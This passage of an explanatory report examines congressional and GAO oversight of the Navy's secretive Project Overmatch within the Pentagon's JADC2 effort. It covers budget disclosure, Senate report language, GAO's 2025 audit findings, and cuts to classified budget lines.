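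The Navy's own conduct also weakens the case for hiding totals. *Project Overmatch budget details too sensitive to share, Navy says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that NAVWAR cited no new threat when it refused to discuss the budget in 2024. That same month, the Navy gave DefenseScoop a five-year total, which is more informative about the trend than a single year's figure. Still, the Navy is not obliged to keep publishing a figure because it did so before, and the risks may have grown as more ships received the system.

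Withholding the total also makes public oversight harder at home. C4ISRNET's *Navy dramatically increases funding for secretive Project Overmatch* (2022) pointed out that Small was assuring the public of progress when there were no public milestones or spending figures to help hold the program accountable. The Navy released a budget total that spring showing what it wanted to spend, but readers still couldn't see what it had promised to deliver.

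## What has Congress asked for, and what has it received?

Committees in both chambers have pressed the Pentagon for JADC2's costs, schedule and goals, and one of them ordered an audit that included Overmatch. These demands arose from complaints about JADC2 as a whole. Senate appropriators mentioned Overmatch in 2023 without criticizing it, and for fiscal 2023 Congress had given the program more money than the Navy requested.

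### What senators wrote about Overmatch in 2023

In its July 2023 report on the fiscal 2024 defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee grouped Overmatch with Project Convergence and ABMS as "service-led initiatives in pursuit of outcomes similar to those of JADC2". The committee wanted these investments to reinforce one another and to balance immediate needs against long-term design. In that passage, it made no request specific to the Navy and did not mention the program's secrecy.

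The committee called the funding for "Defense-Wide" JADC2 work "diffuse". Defense-Wide is the budget heading for Pentagon offices and agencies that belong to no single service, such as the Chief Digital and AI Office. The committee wrote that because the money was so scattered, overseers could not clearly tell which activities counted as JADC2 or which officials were responsible for its goals. This criticism did not cover Overmatch, because the Navy requests Overmatch's money in its own budget. Carberry described the senators' concern more broadly, saying it was about tracking all the programs and spending on JADC2, but he also reported that both chambers largely supported the request.

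The committee proposed combining the Defense-Wide money into a single program element. According to Federal Budget IQ, the new line would have taken $454 million from a prototyping program and $235 million from the Chief Digital and AI Office. It would also have included $174 million for the Joint Fires Network, a targeting system that the US commander in the Pacific wanted urgently. None of that money came from Overmatch, so the change would not have made the Navy's spending easier to follow.

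The committee also ordered the secretary of defense to send a report within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The report had to name one acquisition executive "responsible and accountable" for JADC2, set out a multiyear funding plan for the capabilities the services would share, and explain how the Pentagon would choose between near-term and long-term work. After that, the secretary was to brief the defense committees twice a year.

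Congress passed the spending bill in March 2024. The negotiators' statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), gave the Senate report's instructions the same weight as their own unless they said otherwise. If they left this order unchanged, the Pentagon's report was due in late June 2024. The Pentagon sends such reports to the committees and need not publish them, so the absence of a public copy would not prove that it missed the deadline.

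Outside observers were still unsure who was in charge a year later. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2*, which cites an April 2025 audit, compares CJADC2 with Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. The association, which lobbies for the Air Force and Space Force, thought it was clear who had to deliver Golden Dome on time and on budget, but not who had to do the same for CJADC2.

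Senate appropriators also proposed a new budget line for Alpha-1, a central set of tools for developing and deploying AI. They asked for a report within 60 days of enactment showing how much each participating service was spending on related work. If the Navy took part, the report would have covered its spending on Alpha-1 work, but not everything Overmatch spends on AI.

### Earlier demands for costs and schedules

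Congress wanted a clearer account of JADC2 from the effort's early days. The fiscal 2021 defense authorization act addressed validated requirements in section 157 and quarterly briefings in section 1076. Senior officers validate requirements by formally agreeing on what a system must do, and any cost estimate made before then is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service suggested that members ask how they could consider JADC2 activities before the Pentagon had validated requirements or estimated costs. It also raised the question of how much the Pentagon was budgeting for an effort that had no official program.

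In June 2022, the House Armed Services Committee's panel on cyber and innovative technologies went further in its draft of the fiscal 2023 authorization bill, which said the committee was "concerned about the Department of Defense's progress" on JADC2, DefenseScoop reported. The panel asked for a GAO review and for inventories of related efforts, with their timelines, goals and possible shortfalls, according to C4ISRNet. Committee staff said they wanted to learn "the state of play". The secretary of defense was to report by the end of the year on which capabilities the forces would get and when, according to Breaking Defense.

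A complete inventory would have to include Overmatch, so the request gave the House committee a way to get the program's schedule alongside those of the other services. The Pentagon could provide the schedule in classified form if necessary and was not required to tell the public anything.

Senators were impatient too, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill that month sought extra money for JADC2, as well as an implementation plan followed by a central hub by October 2024, according to C4ISRNET's *Senators seek boosts for JADC2, cyber mission, hypersonics in defense bill* (2022).

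Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had already signed an implementation plan for JADC2 in March 2022. Federal Budget IQ noted that the plan's milestones and resource needs are classified, and the public received only a summary of the accompanying strategy. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the plan answered the committees' questions about Overmatch.

### GAO's audit of the wider effort

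The House committee received its audit nearly three years after requesting it. GAO began work in December 2022 and published its report, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), on April 8, 2025.

The auditors read classified and unclassified planning documents, including some on Overmatch, ABMS and Project Convergence. They interviewed officials from the services and from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as space or transport. They also reviewed the Pentagon's status briefings to congressional staff. Staff were therefore getting some updates on CJADC2, but GAO does not say how often or how much the updates covered Overmatch.

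GAO's main finding was that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or tracking progress toward its goals. The team coordinating the effort had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several technical guides. But officials from the Air Force and some combatant commands told GAO that these documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, were among those who said they needed guidance on what to prioritize.

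The auditors did see progress on requirements. In October 2024 the coordinating team finished a document listing 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets continuously, generating and choosing courses of action, and sharing data with allies. GAO said the list gave the Pentagon a clearer target than before, but found that the department still had no way to measure the services' progress toward it.

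GAO's audit covers Overmatch only briefly, describing its purpose in one row of a table that also covers the Army and Air Force programs, missile defense, nuclear command and the intelligence agencies. Writing about these efforts as a group, GAO said that how much they contribute to CJADC2 "is not clear". GAO was criticizing the Pentagon for failing to measure those contributions, including Overmatch's. It did not assess whether Overmatch works, what it costs or whether it is on schedule.

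The audit contains more concrete information about AI in an Army unit than in the Navy's program. Officials of the XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that they believed advanced AI tools could eventually raise that to 5,000. Congress can later check this forecast, which came from the people running the experiments, but GAO published nothing comparable for Overmatch.

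### Classification as an obstacle to sharing data

GAO also found that overly restrictive classification was significantly hindering the sharing of command and control data. Much of this data shows where forces are in real time or could reveal how the US obtained it, so there are good reasons to protect it. But each level of classification may be confined to certain networks, and some information carries a further label, NOFORN, that bars all foreigners from seeing it. Officials told GAO that a secret database critical to cooperation between the US, Britain and Australia carried this label. Such labels can be hard to remove even when officials agree that sharing would serve US interests.

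The services can decide how to classify their data, but that authority does not cover arranging transfers between classification levels. Combatant command and service officials said this caused some of the longest delays. Neither the coordinating team nor the Chief Digital and AI Office had the authority to fix the problem, so GAO wanted senior Pentagon leaders to intervene.

This finding is about soldiers and allies who cannot get data they need to fight. It is not evidence that the Navy overclassifies Overmatch's budget or keeps information from Congress. It could still matter to Overmatch because the Navy is building a joint network with its Five Eyes partners, and a good connection will not help if American crews cannot release a target track to a Canadian or Australian ship. GAO did not examine whether Overmatch has this problem.

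### The Pentagon's reply

GAO made three recommendations to the secretary of defense:

- Set up a framework that guides command and control investments and tracks progress toward CJADC2's goals.
- Find a way to collect lessons from experiments and operations and share them across the department.
- Identify, assess and address the main obstacles, which include classification, incompatible systems and poor collaboration between organizations.

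The Pentagon agreed with the second and third recommendations and partly agreed with the first. It argued that the secretary could judge the services' investments through capability portfolio management, a process for overseeing related programs together. GAO accepted that this process could largely serve that purpose. But the Pentagon had not fully implemented it for CJADC2, and GAO insisted that it include clear guidance and an accurate way to track progress.

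GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open. A recommendation stays open until GAO confirms what the agency has done, so the Pentagon may have started work that GAO has not yet verified. The first recommendation matters most for Overmatch because, without a common measure, Congress can learn how many ships have the system without knowing how much it helps the Navy fight alongside the other services.

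The audit shows that GAO could obtain documents on Overmatch, classified or not, and GAO did not complain that the Navy had refused it access. But the auditors were studying the whole Pentagon effort, so they did not need to review Overmatch's classified budget lines or test results, and nothing in their report indicates that they did.

ABMS has received closer public scrutiny than Overmatch. In April 2020, GAO found that the Air Force had begun developing ABMS without key elements of a business case, such as a cost estimate. House members then asked for another review, and GAO published one covering ABMS and JADC2 in January 2023. A similar review of Overmatch might have to be classified, and the public might not see its findings for a long time.

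### How a secret audit reaches the public

GAO's work on the Navy's uncrewed vessels shows how long that can take. The House Armed Services Committee asked for the review in its report on the fiscal 2022 authorization bill, and GAO issued a classified report in March 2025. The public version, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), came out 15 months later, on June 15, 2026. It omits classified information about the Navy's strategic plans, its robotic systems and the technologies behind them.

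Despite those omissions, the summary includes GAO's finding that changing leaders and shifting priorities had slowed the Navy's progress. Uncrewed craft competed for money with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which left little for the newer systems. The Navy published a plan in 2021 to develop them faster but had not made the planned changes by March 2025. GAO recommended that the Navy manage these systems as a single portfolio, develop them in quicker cycles and define who is responsible for what.

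The Navy agreed orally in March 2025 and has since taken some steps that could help, but GAO still listed all three recommendations as open when it released the public summary. GAO also suggested that Congress amend a 2021 law so that the Navy could give responsibility for acquiring autonomous systems to a leader with enough authority. Members cleared to see the classified report could have started work on the amendment in March 2025, but outside experts and voters could not have known from the public summary that it was needed until June 2026.

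Gilday linked uncrewed craft to Overmatch from the start, but GAO's public findings concern how the Navy organizes and pays for the craft, not the network that connects them. GAO still published serious criticism of Navy management without revealing the technology, so the Navy's need to protect Overmatch's design would not by itself prevent a public summary of an audit. The case also means that the lack of a public GAO report devoted to Overmatch does not prove that nobody has audited it.

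### Does secrecy protect a program from cuts?

Congress treated the funding requests for Overmatch and ABMS very differently. It cut the Air Force's fiscal 2021 request for ABMS nearly in half, from $302.3 million to $158.7 million. Senate appropriators had proposed $208.8 million in November 2020 because they found the program's requirements and acquisition strategy "unclear", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Appropriators Question ABMS Spending*. They also wanted the Air Force's acquisition chief to explain the strategy with the next budget, and the secretary of the Air Force to summarize related programs.

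Two years later, Congress gave Overmatch more than the Navy requested. Comparing Overmatch with the Air Force's ABMS is too weak a basis for concluding that openness hurt the Air Force's funding or that secrecy helped the Navy's. Gilday started Overmatch on the first day of fiscal 2021, months after the Navy had submitted its budget, so appropriators had no Overmatch request to cut alongside the one for ABMS. The public also cannot see whether appropriators used the classified annex to attach conditions to the later increase.

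Appropriators certainly do cut secret programs. In its July 2023 report the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended these reductions to code-named Navy research lines for fiscal 2024:

| Budget line | Requested | Recommended cut | Cut as share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk Coral | $687.8 million | $195.0 million | 28% |
| Link Plumeria | $2,100.5 million | $111.0 million | 5% |
| Retract Juniper | $271.1 million | $53.8 million | 20% |
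| Link Evergreen | $547.0 million | $31.0 million | 6% |
| Retract Maple | $420.5 million | $30.0 million | 7% |
| Total | $4,026.9 million | $420.8 million | 10% |

The only public explanation for each cut is "classified adjustment". For open programs in the same table, the committee gave reasons. For example, it cut $10.1 million from the Navy's new frigate for "unjustified growth" in one part of the work, and $27 million from a submarine reactor line because the Navy had overestimated its spending.

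No public information connects any of the five lines to Overmatch, and Link Plumeria is the Navy's next fighter. Each of the five lines is larger than the $192 million the Navy said it wanted for Overmatch that year. Overmatch's money could instead be in the Navy's single research line for "classified programs", where the committee recommended adding $9.6 million to a request of about $2 billion. A cut or an increase for Overmatch could go unnoticed in a total that size.

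Classification therefore hides appropriators' reasons for funding cuts from the public but doesn't prevent the cuts. Federal Budget IQ suggested that if the Pentagon worries about publishing too much, it could give Congress the JADC2 funding details in classified form. It cited the Army's Future Combat Systems, an earlier modernization effort that cost billions of dollars and produced little, as a reason to track the spending. A classified table of all JADC2 spending would let the committees check whether the Navy's published Overmatch totals include every classified budget line.
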